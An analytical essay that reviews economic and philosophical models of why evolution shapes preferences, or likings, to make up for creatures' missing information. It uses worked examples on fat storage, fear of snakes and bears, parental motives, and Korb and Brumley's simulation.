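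A direct liking helps much less when the individual partly corrects its estimate. Suppose the individual in the example corrects its worthless signal halfway, so that its estimate of *q* lies midway between the random number and the true value of 1/3. Its success rate without any liking is now 54.2%. The best liking falls from 1/3 to 1/12 and raises the success rate to only 54.5%, a gain about a seventh as large as before. Direct likings are therefore most valuable to creatures whose beliefs are very hard to improve, although Samuelson and Swinkels argue that direct likings would still be of some use even with the best single rule.

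## Why put inherited knowledge into likings rather than beliefs or reflexes?

A direct liking can also help an individual that reasons well but lacks information. Rayo and Robson study this case in the November 2012 draft of their paper. In their model, fitness depends on an action, *x*, and a hidden state of the world, σ. For example, *x* could be the kilos of fat an animal puts on before winter, and σ the kilos it will need.

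Nobody knows σ in advance, but two kinds of information help to estimate it. The inherited information, *s*, is the evidence from thousands of past winters about how much fat such an animal needs. The local information, *t*, is what this animal observes this autumn, such as an early frost or a poor crop of nuts. (In the previous section, *t* stood for an individual's estimate.) Evolution shapes the utility function based on *s*, and the animal then acts on *t*.

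The best action depends on both *s* and *t*. Rayo and Robson ask which utility function would lead the individual to choose it. The answer depends on whether the individual knows *s* and whether its utility function can change with *t*.

| | Utility can change with *t* | Utility cannot change with *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Individual knows *s* | Offspring alone | Offspring alone |
| Individual doesn't know *s* | Reward for one fixed action in each situation | Offspring plus a direct liking |

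An individual that knows *s* has both clues, so it can simply maximise its expected offspring.

If the individual doesn't know *s* but its utility can change with *t*, nature can make it an automaton by giving the best action for each possible *t* a utility of 1 and every other action 0. The animal needs no beliefs about the winter, because its utility function already specifies the best action for every situation. (This would also work for an individual that knew *s*, but it would be unnecessary.) Rayo and Robson consider a complete automaton unrealistic, since the animal would have to be born with an immense list of responses. Just twenty yes-or-no facts about local conditions would require more than a million entries. They accept that utility changes somewhat with local conditions. For example, a cold drink is more pleasant to someone who is too hot.

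In the remaining case, the individual doesn't know *s* and its utility doesn't change with *t*. Rayo and Robson think this case describes humans best. If such an individual valued only offspring, it would act on *t* alone and use nothing that could be learned from past winters.

### A liking that makes up for missing knowledge

Rayo and Robson's main theorem is that this individual can still make the best choice that the two clues allow. Its utility function can take the form

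*U* = *F*(*x*, σ) + *L*(*x*, *s*),

where *F* is fitness and *L* is a direct liking for the action. The liking depends on how much the individual does and on *s*. It doesn't depend on *t*, which nature can't foresee.

The theorem assumes that a higher *s* or a higher *t* makes a high σ more likely, and that a higher σ makes each extra kilo of fat more valuable. It also assumes that each extra kilo does less good than the one before. For a given *s*, the best *x* therefore rises steadily with *t*, so each amount of fat is best for exactly one value of *t*, written τ(*x*).

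To see why the theorem holds, let *M*(*x*, *t*) be the extra fitness per kilo that an animal expects from slightly more fat, if it already has *x* kilos and has observed *t*. Rayo and Robson give the liking a slope of −*M*(*x*, τ(*x*)). An animal that observed τ(*x*) ought to stop at *x*, and this slope cancels exactly what it would expect to gain or lose by going further. For an animal that has observed *t*, the slope of expected utility is then

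*M*(*x*, *t*) − *M*(*x*, τ(*x*)).

At the best amount, τ(*x*) equals *t* and the slope is zero. If the animal has too little fat, *x* is the right amount for some lower observation, so τ(*x*) is below *t*. Since *M* rises with *t*, the slope is positive and the animal keeps eating. If it has too much fat, the slope is negative. The animal therefore stops at the best amount without learning *s*. This is the same correction at the margin as in Samuelson and Swinkels's first proposition, but the liking applies it separately for every amount.

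Rayo and Robson work through a case in which fitness falls with the square of the error, so *F* = −(*x* − σ)². Suppose that both clues are right on average, that *s* has an error variance of 1 and *t* has an error variance of 4, and that there is no other information about σ. The best estimate weights each clue by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The weight on *s* is

λ = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8,

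so the best choice is 0.8*s* + 0.2*t*. The utility function that leads to it is fitness minus (*x* − *s*)² × λ/(1 − λ), which here is fitness minus 4(*x* − *s*)².

If *s* is 10, the animal feels a discomfort that grows with its distance from 10 kilos, perhaps as hunger when it is thinner and bloating when it is fatter. Suppose a mild autumn gives a *t* of 5. If the animal valued only offspring, it would stop at 5 kilos, but with the liking it stops at 9, which is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5. At 9 kilos, it expects more fat to lower its fitness at a rate of 8 units per kilo, and more fat reduces its discomfort at the same rate.

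When the animal puts on 9 kilos instead of 5, it loses 16 units of fitness by its own estimate but gains 16 by an estimate that uses both clues. Averaged over all possible values of the clues, the expected squared error is 4 for an animal that relies on *t* alone and 0.8 for one with the liking.

An animal could have this utility function without knowing that offspring exist. The function includes fitness, but Rayo and Robson point out that fitness depends on *x* and σ, so one could write the same function in terms of those two alone. The animal would then need some idea of how hard the winter will be, and would have to prefer being fat in a hard winter and lean in a mild one.

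When the individual chooses several things at once, the theorem implies a separate liking for each, but it requires that doing more of one never makes another less worthwhile. Two foods that can replace each other break this condition, because eating more of one makes the other less useful. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an ordinary choice between fruit and meat.

### Why the recovery is complete here

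In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, the best liking recovered only four ninths of what the individual lost through ignorance, but in Rayo and Robson's model it recovers everything. The proof of full recovery uses only the fact that a higher *t* makes the animal expect to need more fat, so it doesn't require the animal to draw the right conclusions from what it observes and still works if the animal consistently misreads *t*.

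Suppose the animal always doubles *t*, so it expects to need 10 kilos when *t* is 5 and 16 when *t* is 8. If *s* is 10, a liking of −9*x*² + 160*x* will make it put on 9 kilos in the first case and 9.6 in the second, which are exactly the right amounts.

The result depends on the assumption that each amount of fat corresponds to one value of a single clue, so the liking can correct the error at that value.

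Random errors break this connection. If passing moods added an error with a variance of 4 to the animal's impression of the autumn, two animals might be inclined to put on the same amount of fat, one after correctly reading a mild autumn and the other after misreading a harsh one. The best liking could then reduce the expected squared error only to 0.89, not to 0.8. The worthless signal in Samuelson and Swinkels's example has a similar effect. The individual in that example can also only accept or reject, so its action reveals even less about what it observed. Real animals respond to many clues, some of them worthless, so a partial recovery is more realistic.

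### Why not inherit the right beliefs?

In Rayo and Robson's model, an animal born knowing *s*, an automaton and an animal with the right liking would all make the same choices, so selection does not favor likings over the alternatives. Rayo and Robson reject innate knowledge as unrealistic, but they concede that animals may rely on likings through an accident of descent, or "phylogenetic happenstance". Once likings led to the best choices available, there was no pressure to replace them. An argument for likings over beliefs has to come from outside the model, for example from how easily each can evolve.

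Samuelson and Swinkels think that tastes evolve much more easily than innate understanding. If some individuals like carrots a little more than others do, selection will favour those whose diets work out best, however complicated the reasons are. An innate understanding of vitamin A would have to cover what the vitamin does in the body and how that affects reproduction, and it would have to evolve by trial and error from among vastly more possibilities. More intelligence would help, but human brains use an unusual amount of energy, and babies' large heads make childbirth dangerous.

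This comparison is unfair because it sets a single taste against a whole theory of nutrition. An animal could instead inherit the belief that carrots are good for its young, with no idea why. Mutations could gradually strengthen or weaken that belief, as they can a taste.

Samuelson and Swinkels also argue that no single rule for turning signals into estimates can suit every situation. An individual without likings uses the same rule to estimate the results of accepting and of rejecting, so it accepts whenever the signal about accepting is more encouraging than the signal about rejecting. A better rule would make its estimates more accurate without changing any of its decisions.

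A liking would change some decisions, and the best liking varies with the situation. In the previous section's example, the best liking for accepting is 1 − 2*q*, where *q* is the probability that rejecting succeeds (1/3 in that example). The individual should have no liking for accepting when *q* is 1/2, and a dislike of 1/3 when *q* is 2/3. Other rules give other formulas, but Samuelson and Swinkels find that under any single rule, having no liking is best for only one value of *q*. A creature that faces many kinds of situation will therefore benefit from likings in most of them.

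The argument is valid, but it assumes that nature can adjust the liking to each situation while the rule stays fixed. If nature could instead bias the individual's estimates in each situation, the result would be the same, because raising the estimated advantage by 0.1 leads to exactly the same choices as a liking of 0.1.

Rayo and Robson's mathematics leads to a similar equivalence. Suppose eating a berry adds one unit of fitness if the berry is wholesome and subtracts one if it is poisonous. The individual can see whether the berry is bright or dull, but lacks the information accumulated through natural selection, which makes it more likely that both bright and dull berries are wholesome.

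| | Bright berry | Dull berry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wholesome, from the colour alone | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that it is wholesome, with nature's information | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| Expected utility with nature's information and payoffs of +1 and −1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expected utility from the colour alone and payoffs of +1.2 and −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

An individual with poorer information but the altered payoffs in the last row values each berry exactly as a better-informed individual would. Rayo and Robson show that such a substitute utility function almost always exists when there are as many possible observations as states of the world. A biologist who saw only which berries the two individuals ate could not tell whether they differed in their beliefs or their likings.

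The difference could show up in other decisions. If both individuals had to bet on whether a stranger who ate a bright berry would fall ill, the better-informed one would put the chance at one in five and the other at one in three.

An accurate belief improves every decision it bears on. An animal that knew how often famine strikes could use that to decide where to live and when to breed, whereas a liking for food would only help it eat enough. A false belief that offsets another mistake is more dangerous, because it can spoil decisions in which the animal wasn't making that mistake. Beliefs also normally change with experience, which misleads animals about rare events such as famine, but a liking for food would probably survive a long run of good years.

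These considerations favour likings where experience is misleading and where the knowledge matters for only a few kinds of decision. They are weaker than Samuelson and Swinkels's claim that tastes are far easier to evolve, but they don't depend on comparing a taste with a theory.

### Reflexes, rules of thumb and a common scale

Some inherited knowledge leads directly to action. Samuelson and Swinkels cite the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux on animals that freeze when they sense danger. Freezing needs no thought, and it has worked over many generations.

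A reflex works well when local information adds little. In the winter example, an animal that always put on 10 kilos, whatever the autumn was like, would have an expected squared error of 1. An animal that also used local information could reduce this only to 0.8. If gathering and processing the information did more harm than this reduction in error did good, the reflex would be better. But if *t* were as accurate as *s*, with an error variance of 1, using both clues would halve the error to 0.5.

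Behaviour can also fall between a fixed reflex and careful calculation, as Vromen (2003) points out in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, a critique of Robson's work. Vromen draws on evolutionary psychologists, who think the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, and on Gerd Gigerenzer's research group, which studies simple rules of thumb, or heuristics. For example, many people fail to apply a basic rule of logic to an abstract problem but do much better when the task is to catch someone cheating on a social agreement. A set of such mechanisms, each triggered by its own cues, could produce flexible behaviour without any general ability to compare options. It would also save time and effort, and might lead to fewer mistakes in recurring situations.

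One argument Vromen criticises is Robson's 2002 claim that, once there are enough options, the brain needs less storage for utilities than for choices. With 100 foods, it could store either 100 utilities or the better food in each of 4,950 pairs. Vromen objects that hard-wired behaviour need not work pair by pair, and that comparing utilities takes effort every time the individual chooses. Both points are fair, but the obvious way to avoid storing thousands of pairs is to store one ranking of all the foods, and a ranking is already a simple utility function.

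Vromen also objects that Robson's individuals need a good memory. In the companion model of 2001, they try two options in turn and keep a running total of the difference in results until it is large enough to choose between them. Vromen suggests a simpler rule of repeating an action if the last result was satisfying and switching if it wasn't.

In the earlier example of two berry bushes, a forager following this rule stays after getting two handfuls and switches after getting one. It makes two thirds of its visits to bush A, the better one, and averages 1.56 handfuls per visit, compared with 1.50 for choosing at random and 1.67 for always visiting A. The forager never settles on the better bush, but it gets a third of the possible gain over random choice with almost no memory.

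However, the forager can follow this rule only if two handfuls satisfy it and one doesn't. The heuristic replaces the calculation but still depends on a liking for food. Vromen nearly concedes this in a footnote, where he finds it hard to see how nature could produce automatic responses to goods except through likings and dislikings. Likings can themselves work as rules of thumb. In Mohlin and Rigos's model (*Preferences as Heuristics*, 2024), the individual has limited ability to judge which of two actions is better. A stronger preference for one action makes the individual less likely to miss it when it is better, but more likely to take it when it isn't. The best preference balances the two errors, much as in Samuelson and Swinkels's model.

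Vromen's objection to the division between beliefs and likings is harder to answer. He defends the view that a single mechanism can produce both, and that people's preferences for particular goods are outputs of this mechanism rather than fixed inputs to their decisions. If so, the models may describe what people choose without describing anything separate in the brain that corresponds to a utility function. Vromen rightly complains that Robson offers no evidence that human ancestors ever competed with automata. He notes that critics have called evolutionary psychology's stories untested, though he thinks its supporters have done more to test theirs.

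Specialised mechanisms can call for different actions at the same time, as when a thirsty animal sees both water and a predator. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) argues that preferences evolved to help with such conflicts. Spurrett uses "preference" to mean a state, conscious or not, that represents how valuable an action is in the present circumstances. Drinking and hiding have different benefits and drawbacks, but an animal that values both on one scale can choose the better action, and change its choice as it gets thirstier or the danger passes.

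An animal can sometimes manage with something simpler than likings. When sea slugs lay eggs, they release a hormone that suppresses feeding, which stops them from eating the eggs. The slug doesn't have to compare the value of its eggs with that of a meal, because egg-laying overrides feeding. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has suggested that a fixed order of priorities like this is enough for most animals.

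Spurrett replies that a fixed order of priorities prevents an animal from making worthwhile trade-offs. If avoiding predators always came before eating, a starving animal would stay hidden from a hawk that was almost certainly too far away to matter. A fixed order also doesn't settle choices within one activity. For example, herring gulls prefer to sit on some eggs over others, depending on their size, shape and colour. A common scale doesn't have to take many extra resources, either. In experiments, activity in the circuits that produce eye movements varied with the reward the animal could expect, so the brain can represent value in circuits it already uses for movement.

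In another experiment, Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover had rats trade off electrical stimulation of the brain against sugar solution. They concluded that orderly choice requires a common scale. Spurrett claims only that a common scale is one good way to choose efficiently, and that whether it evolves depends on the resources it requires and the available alternatives.

That is a good reason for an animal to score its actions, but it doesn't explain what the scores should measure. An animal would also have a common scale if it scored every action by expected offspring. The case for giving food its own value still depends on what the animal doesn't know about food and offspring.

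### Should a parent want the child's welfare or its own comfort?

Inherited knowledge can also shape desires in more than one way. Human parents may look after their children because they want them to do well for the children's own sake, or only because they want to avoid the distress they feel when a child is in trouble. Either desire would lead to care, which usually raises the parent's own fitness, so either could evolve without genetic self-sacrifice.

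The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that selection probably produced a parent's direct desire for their child's welfare, perhaps alongside the desire for pleasure. They saw no reason to think the direct desire was less likely to arise or would take more energy to maintain, so they compared the two desires on reliability. In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich (2006) finds only one of their arguments powerful.

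Sober and Wilson point out that motivating parents through pleasure and pain involves more steps that can fail. A parent who directly wants to help the child has to notice that the child needs help and work out what to do. A parent who seeks only comfort must also feel bad about the child's trouble and expect to feel better after helping. If each step worked 95% of the time, the parent with the direct desire would help in 90% of cases and the comfort-seeking parent in 81%. The comfort-seeking parent's distress also has to be strong enough to outweigh other pleasures, such as chocolate ice cream.

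Stich replies that fear has the same apparent weaknesses. A direct desire to take cover when we notice danger would make fear unnecessary, and fear has to be much stronger for a tiger than for a stubbed toe, yet selection produced it. Sober and Wilson also argue that two motives would be safer than one, because each could back up the other. Stich answers that backups have drawbacks and that selection often doesn't produce them, which is why people have no spare heart or liver.

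Learning is a more serious problem for the comfort-seeking parent. If it spends several nights caring for a sick child and feels no better, it may conclude that helping doesn't relieve its distress, and then it will have no reason to help again. Sober and Wilson say that the desire to help would last only if the parent were "trapped by an unalterable illusion". A direct desire for the child's welfare doesn't depend on a belief that experience could overturn.

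Stich accepts that this is a powerful argument, but thinks that selection could have made the illusion unalterable. Some mental states work like beliefs but hardly respond to evidence. Speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't describe, and keep following them even if they hold mistaken theories about them. Young children also seem to have innate assumptions about physical objects that still affect their judgements after they grow up and learn better. If the expectation that helping will bring relief is equally fixed, the comfort-seeking parent will be just as reliable. Stich concludes that the evolutionary argument doesn't settle which kind of desire parents have. In the abstract of a later talk, *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, he adds that it may be premature to look for such an explanation, because it is far from clear that people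 have ultimate desires for the well-being of others.

Stich's reply also weakens the case for likings over beliefs. A few misleading experiences could overturn an ordinary belief that carrots are good for one's young, but not a belief as fixed as a rule of grammar. To guide behaviour over many generations, inherited knowledge has to survive the experience of individuals who see too little to judge it, and some beliefs would survive this, as likings usually do.

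## Are the strongest likings for the things that matter most to fitness?

If likings store what a creature can't find out for itself, one might expect the strongest likings to be for whatever raises fitness most. A food that adds twice as much to fitness as another would then be twice as attractive. *Multilevel evolutionary developmental optimization (MEDO)* (2019), a theoretical paper that treats minds as evolving systems, takes this proportional view, stating that the strength of a selective pressure corresponds to the strength of a valuation. *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, a report on animal feelings by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a looser version, in which pleasure and pain roughly reflect what is good or bad for fitness.

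The proportional view is plausible only if it is about how much one more unit of a good would add to fitness. People die without water, but someone who has just drunk three glasses gains nothing from a fourth and doesn't want it.

In Robson and Robalino's foraging model, the proportional view is exactly right. The individual knows how likely it is to find each food in each place but not how food affects births. Nature has information about the effect on births but not about the chances of finding food. One utility function that leads to the best choices is the fitness function itself, which values each food at what it adds to the rate of births. Suppose a handful of nuts adds 0.02 offspring and a handful of berries adds 0.01, and the individual has a 25% chance of finding nuts if it looks for them or a 40% chance of finding berries. Looking for nuts is the better choice because it adds 0.005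 offspring on average, compared with 0.004 for berries, but an individual that liked both foods equally would look for berries because it is more likely to find them.

That individual is equally ignorant about what every food does for its fitness, so its likings have to supply all of that information. Real creatures probably understand some goods better than others. In the April 2013 abstract of their paper, Rayo and Robson called the proportional view "incomplete" and gave weight to both the significance of an outcome and the individual's ignorance of it. In the April 2014 revision, they called the view "inaccurate" and argued that the preference for an outcome is "determined by the individual's degree of ignorance regarding its significance". The 2013 wording fits the mathematics better.

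### Value, ignorance and the slope of a line

Samuelson and Swinkels give an example in which the true average advantage of accepting an option rises in a straight line with the individual's estimate of it:

E[*p* − *q* | δ = *t*] = *a* + *bt*.

Here *a* is the true average advantage when the individual thinks the two actions are equally good, and *b* is how much the true advantage rises when the estimate rises by one point. Both are positive. The best liking *y* makes the individual undecided when the true average advantage is zero, so *a* − *by* = 0 and

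*y* = *a*/*b*.

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, the best liking is 0.2. If *b* then falls to 0.1, the best liking rises to 1, which overrides every belief the individual could have.

Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking works like this. People can partly control it, but they can't bear to go without it for more than a few seconds, and they are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking for longer would be a good idea. The urge to cough after swallowing water the wrong way at a dinner party is similar.

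A large *a* also leads to a strong liking, but *a* is not the average value of the good. Write *v* for the true average advantage of accepting, over all encounters, and *d* for the individual's average estimate of it. Then *v* = *a* + *bd*, and the best liking becomes

*y* = *v*/*b* − *d*.

The table applies this to four imaginary goods.

| Good | True average advantage, *v* | Average estimate, *d* | Slope, *b* | Best liking, *y* |
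|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well understood | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Underrated | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Overrated, with fairly good signals | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Overrated, with poor signals | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The last good contributes less than half as much to fitness as any of the others, but it needs by far the strongest liking. The individual also overestimates the last two goods on average, yet it still does better with a liking for them, because a liking changes only close decisions, and in those the individual is too pessimistic. For instance, it is too optimistic about the third good in a typical encounter, but when it thinks that accepting would lower its chance of success by 0.2, accepting actually makes no difference.

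The best liking still rises with a good's value, *v*, if the individual's estimates stay the same. The proportional view is exactly right if *b* is the same for every good and the individual's average estimate is either always zero or always the same fraction of the true value.

The equation also shows why the proportional view can look right even when direct likings don't follow it. The individual decides whether to accept a good based on its estimate plus its liking, which on average add up to *d* + *y* = *v*/*b*. The total is 0.3 for both the well-understood good and the underrated one, although the individual directly likes only the second. Among goods with the same slope, the overall desire is therefore proportional to value. If the individual underestimates a good on average, more of that desire is direct liking and less is expected benefit. A low slope makes the overall desire stronger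 than the good's value would suggest.

### Accurate on average, too hopeful at the margin

If the relationship is not a straight line, even these averages can mislead. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the individual's beliefs about both actions are right on average, but selection favours a dislike.

Rejecting the option always has a 1/4 chance of success. The individual's signal of that chance is a random number between 0 and 1/2, which averages 1/4. The individual perfectly observes the chance of success from accepting, *p*, which is usually low and occasionally high (its density is −ln *p*) and also averages 1/4. The option might be a hunt that usually yields little but occasionally yields a lot.

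The individual is undecided only when *p* equals the random number, so *p* can't be above 1/2 in a close decision. The individual recognises the best opportunities at once and accepts them, so they are never close decisions. Among close decisions, *p* averages only about 0.18, and accepting is therefore worse than rejecting by about 7 percentage points. The best *y* is about −0.06, which raises the success rate slightly, from 32.3% to 32.7%, even though the individual's errors average zero.

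### Equal stakes, unequal feelings

The clearest support for the ignorance view is an example in Rayo and Robson's 2012 draft, in which an individual makes two separate choices. Each choice has an ideal amount, and fitness falls with the square of the error, meaning the distance from that amount. An error of a given size is equally harmful in either choice, so if the strength of feelings depended only on how much fitness was at stake, both choices should arouse equally strong feelings.

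The strongest likings are generally not for the things that matter most to fitness. As in the earlier winter example, the individual feels a discomfort that grows as it moves away from the amount that inherited information recommends. The weight on that discomfort is λ/(1 − λ), which equals the error variance of the individual's local information divided by the error variance of the inherited information. If a mistake would do the same harm in two choices, but these variances are 16 and 1 in the first and 1 and 4 in the second, the weights are 16 and 1/4. The discomfort is then 64 times as strong in the first choice for the same departure from the recommended amount.

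Rayo and Robson measure the individual's autonomy by how much its choice responds to its own information, relative to the choice of an individual that valued only offspring. Its autonomy is about 6% in the first of these two choices and about 80% in the second.

Stakes still matter in this model. If errors in the first choice were three times as harmful, the best discomfort would be three times as strong, because its slope must cancel an expected effect on fitness that is three times as large. In this example, the strength of the feeling therefore equals the stakes multiplied by the individual's relative ignorance.

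Rayo and Robson also apply the model to work. Suppose that a given amount of effort always reduces fitness equally but brings a return that varies with the task. The best utility function multiplies this reduction by 1/(1 − λ) and adds a direct pleasure in the task, which depends on the return that inherited information leads the individual to expect. The individual therefore weighs effort at five times its effect on fitness if λ is 0.8, but at only 1.25 times if λ is 0.2. Rayo and Robson find it plausible that a ten-kilometre walk feels less tiring with a magnificent view than on the way to work. The same exertion would then feel different even though its effect on the body was the same, but they offer no measurements of how tired walkers feel.

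### Snakes and mushrooms, bears and rivers

Most people are afraid of snakes, even after hearing that a particular snake is harmless. Few are afraid of mushrooms, although both can be deadly and both can be good to eat. To explain this, Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snake bite. A person who isn't bitten notices nothing. In their example, eating a poisonous mushroom once is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once. It kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise causes serious discomfort.

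A person who survives eating the mushroom knows not to eat it again, so the total risk stays at 0.2%. But crossing the swamp safely gives people no reason to stop, and someone who crosses it every day has a 31% chance of dying within a year and a 97% chance of dying within ten.

People also learn very little from crossing safely. If there was initially a 10% chance that the swamp had poisonous snakes, a hundred uneventful crossings should lower it only to 9.1%. Most people would probably feel much safer than that. Even a small chance of snakes can therefore make it worth keeping people out of the swamp, while letting them try the mushroom does little harm.

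Rayo and Robson's example is a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. The hiker inevitably worries more about polar bears than about rivers. A river is less dangerous per encounter, but the hiker crosses so many that rivers are the greater danger overall. Rayo and Robson give no figures, but if one bear had a 1% chance of killing the hiker and each of fifty rivers had a 0.1% chance, the combined risk from the rivers would be about 5%.

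They say the difference depends on who has the better information. Large animals with fangs and claws have long been dangerous, and there are few good reasons to approach one, so the hiker's own judgement adds little. But there are often good reasons to cross a river, and the hiker can see how deep and fast it is that day.

Neither example is strong evidence against the proportional view, because each depends on a different way of counting danger. Snakes are less dangerous than mushrooms on a single occasion but far more dangerous as a habit. Bears are less dangerous than rivers over a whole trek but more so per encounter. A fear affects one decision at a time, so it is natural to measure danger per decision, including any later risks the decision leads the person to take. By this measure, snakes are more dangerous than mushrooms and bears are more dangerous than rivers, so the proportional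 view predicts both fears correctly.

The informational account better explains how stubborn the fears are. It implies that people should readily cross a river once they see that it is shallow, but should still avoid a snake after someone tells them it is harmless. This fits Samuelson and Swinkels's description of the fear of snakes, as well as experiments in which monkeys learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers. However, the odds in the swamp example are invented.

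Other pressures can affect how strong a feeling is. Rethink Priorities reports a suggestion that some prey animals evolved a higher tolerance of pain because predators pick out prey that look injured. Another suggestion is that humans came to feel more pain in some situations because visible distress brings help. In both cases, the same injury could hurt more or less depending on who is watching, regardless of what the individual knows about injuries. Very strong feelings can also do harm, since intense pain may leave an animal unable to act. Samuelson and Swinkels's model does not include this harm, so a liking of 1 in the model may be stronger than is good for a real animal.

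### Korb and Brumley's simulation

Korb and Brumley accept that likings make up for errors in predicting fitness, an idea they call Gap Theory. But they object to what they call the Non-Association Thesis, the claim that an action's utility is unrelated to its effect on fitness. They attribute this claim to both pairs of economists and quote the 2014 abstract as an example.

Attributing this view to Samuelson and Swinkels is wrong, though that abstract does invite the reading. In their example, the best liking is *a*/*b*, which rises with *a*. They say that a choice with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility, and that this is why people have a powerful urge to flee dangerous animals.

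Korb and Brumley are right that errors in prediction need not be random. They suggest that a creature might underestimate how good the good actions are and how bad the bad ones are. It would then need to like the good actions and dislike the bad ones, which would produce the association between liking and fitness that most people expect.

A liking helps correct only one kind of underestimate. Suppose an action has a true average advantage of 0.2 and the individual's average estimate is 0.1. If the individual's estimate is too low by 0.1 in every encounter, *b* is 1 and the best liking is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the individual instead halves the true advantage in every encounter, its average error is the same, but *b* is 2 and the best liking is 0.2/2 − 0.1 = 0, because it already chooses the better action every time.

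Korb and Brumley also ran a simulation that starts with 40 individuals on a 41 by 41 grid whose opposite edges join. Each individual chooses between action A, which leads to an offspring with probability *p*, and an alternative that does so with probability *q*. It chooses A if the sum of its estimate of A's advantage and its inherited liking for A, *y*, is above zero. The offspring takes a neighbouring square if that square is free, and inherits its parent's liking with a small random change. Korb and Brumley did 30 runs of 501 time steps for each setting.

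In the first experiment, the estimates stayed fixed and only the likings evolved. Korb and Brumley then measured how the liking for A correlated with the number of offspring across the individuals in each run.

| *p* | *q* | Estimate of *p* | Estimate of *q* | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.0125 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.0002 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.0120 |

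They conclude that the correlation is negative when individuals overestimate A, positive when they underestimate it and absent when they are accurate. But the sign also matches which action is better. In the last row, individuals underestimate both probabilities by 0.01, so their estimate of the difference is right and under Gap Theory they should have no liking. The correlation is probably positive because anyone with a dislike of A stronger than 0.05 picks the worse action and has fewer offspring.

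The correlations are also tiny. Even the largest would mean that differences in liking account for less than 0.02% of the variation in offspring. This is unsurprising, because *p* and *q* never change during a run, so the individuals have nothing to judge. In the last row, every individual with a *y* above −0.05 always chooses A, so one with a liking of 5 does exactly as well as one with no liking.

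Another difficulty is that the simulation has only one action that individuals can like or dislike. These correlations therefore compare individuals who differ in how much they like the same thing, while the dispute is about why people like some goods more than others.

In the second experiment, the estimates could also evolve. The table shows the average liking for A at the end of the runs in which individuals initially underestimated A.

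| | Estimates evolve from the start | Estimates evolve from step 150 | Estimates never evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking evolves from the start | 0.630 | 0.838 | 0.876 |
| Liking evolves from step 150 | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.705 |

When likings evolved first and estimates second, the average liking reached 0.838, compared with 0.402 for the reverse order. It was highest, at 0.876, when the estimates never evolved. Part of the difference between the rows arises because likings that start earlier have 150 more steps to grow. But within each row the likings have equal time, and they still end up stronger the later the estimates begin to improve. Better estimates seem to reduce the need for a liking, as Gap Theory predicts.

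Korb and Brumley take the second experiment as support for their view that feelings evolved before prediction. They argue that early likings had to match fitness or the creatures that had them would have died out, and that prediction could not undo this match when it evolved later. Old likings could well persist, since a mutation that corrects a mistaken belief can do harm if a liking already makes up for the mistake. But those likings would be stronger than a well-informed creature needs.

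The strength of the likings in the simulation is hard to interpret. Where individuals began by overestimating A and their estimates never evolved, Gap Theory predicts a dislike, but the average liking still reached 0.721. An excessive liking for the better action does not reduce fitness in the simulation, so likings can drift upwards. *An empirical study of the co-evolution of utility and predictive ability* (Korb, Brumley and Kopp, 2016) again presents simulation as a way to find out how utility and prediction evolve together. To settle whether the strongest likings are for the most valuable goods, a simulation would need several goods, and chances of success that vary enough for an excessive liking to lead to bad choices.

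## Why does the presence of other options change what we want?

The models so far attach one liking to each good, but an individual can meet the same good in very different circumstances. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak that is ready to eat with one that requires a dangerous hunt. The steaks taste the same, so a single liking has to guide both decisions.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that people's judgement is more reliable about hunting than about eating. Migration routes and hunting conditions could change within a few years, too fast for natural selection to follow, but hunters could see the changes. If a hunter thought a trip was too dangerous, it probably was. The value of eating was much more stable, and famine could return after many good years, so someone who thought food was too plentiful to bother with a steak could easily be wrong. People with a strong liking for steak would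 go on hunts they should avoid, while those with a weak liking would pass up meals they needed.

Natural selection could add a dislike of exertion or a fear of predators, but the ways people get food change too quickly for selection to attach a suitable feeling to each one. The sight and smell of a cooked steak are more reliable cues. If it feels bad to leave a steak uneaten when it is in sight, people will eat it more readily but be no keener to hunt.

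In *choice-set dependence*, the presence of an option that someone doesn't choose changes the utility of the one they do. For example, the same salad is less satisfying when steak is also available. Eating salad only when there is no steak isn't enough to qualify, because fixed likings for both foods would lead to the same behaviour.

### A utility for leaving the steak uneaten

In Samuelson and Swinkels's extended model, chance determines whether an individual chooses between hunting and staying at home, or between eating and refusing a steak that is already there. It succeeds with probability *p*₁ if it hunts, *p*₂ if it eats the steak that is already there, and *q* if it does neither. Eating steak adds utility *y*, the direct liking for steak, in both situations. Refusing the visible steak adds a separate utility, *z*, which is negative if refusing feels bad. Staying at home adds nothing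 because no steak is in view.

The individual hunts when *y* + δ₁ > 0 and eats the visible steak when *y* − *z* + δ₂ > 0, where δ₁ and δ₂ are its estimates of *p*₁ − *q* and *p*₂ − *q*. The total push is therefore *y* towards hunting and *y* − *z* towards the visible steak.

As in the model with one situation, the best push makes the individual undecided exactly when the two actions are equally good on average. Selection can set *y* to achieve this for the hunt and then set *z* to achieve it for the visible steak. Samuelson and Swinkels's second proposition says that the best *z* is zero if and only if some estimate *t*\* satisfies

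E[*p*₁ − *q* | δ₁ = *t*\*] = E[*p*₂ − *q* | δ₂ = *t*\*] = 0.

Choice-set dependence is absent only if the same estimate marks the break-even point in both situations. The individual can judge better in one situation than in the other, as long as its errors at the break-even point are the same. Such a match would usually be a coincidence, so Samuelson and Swinkels expect choice-set dependence to be normal in creatures that misjudge their options.

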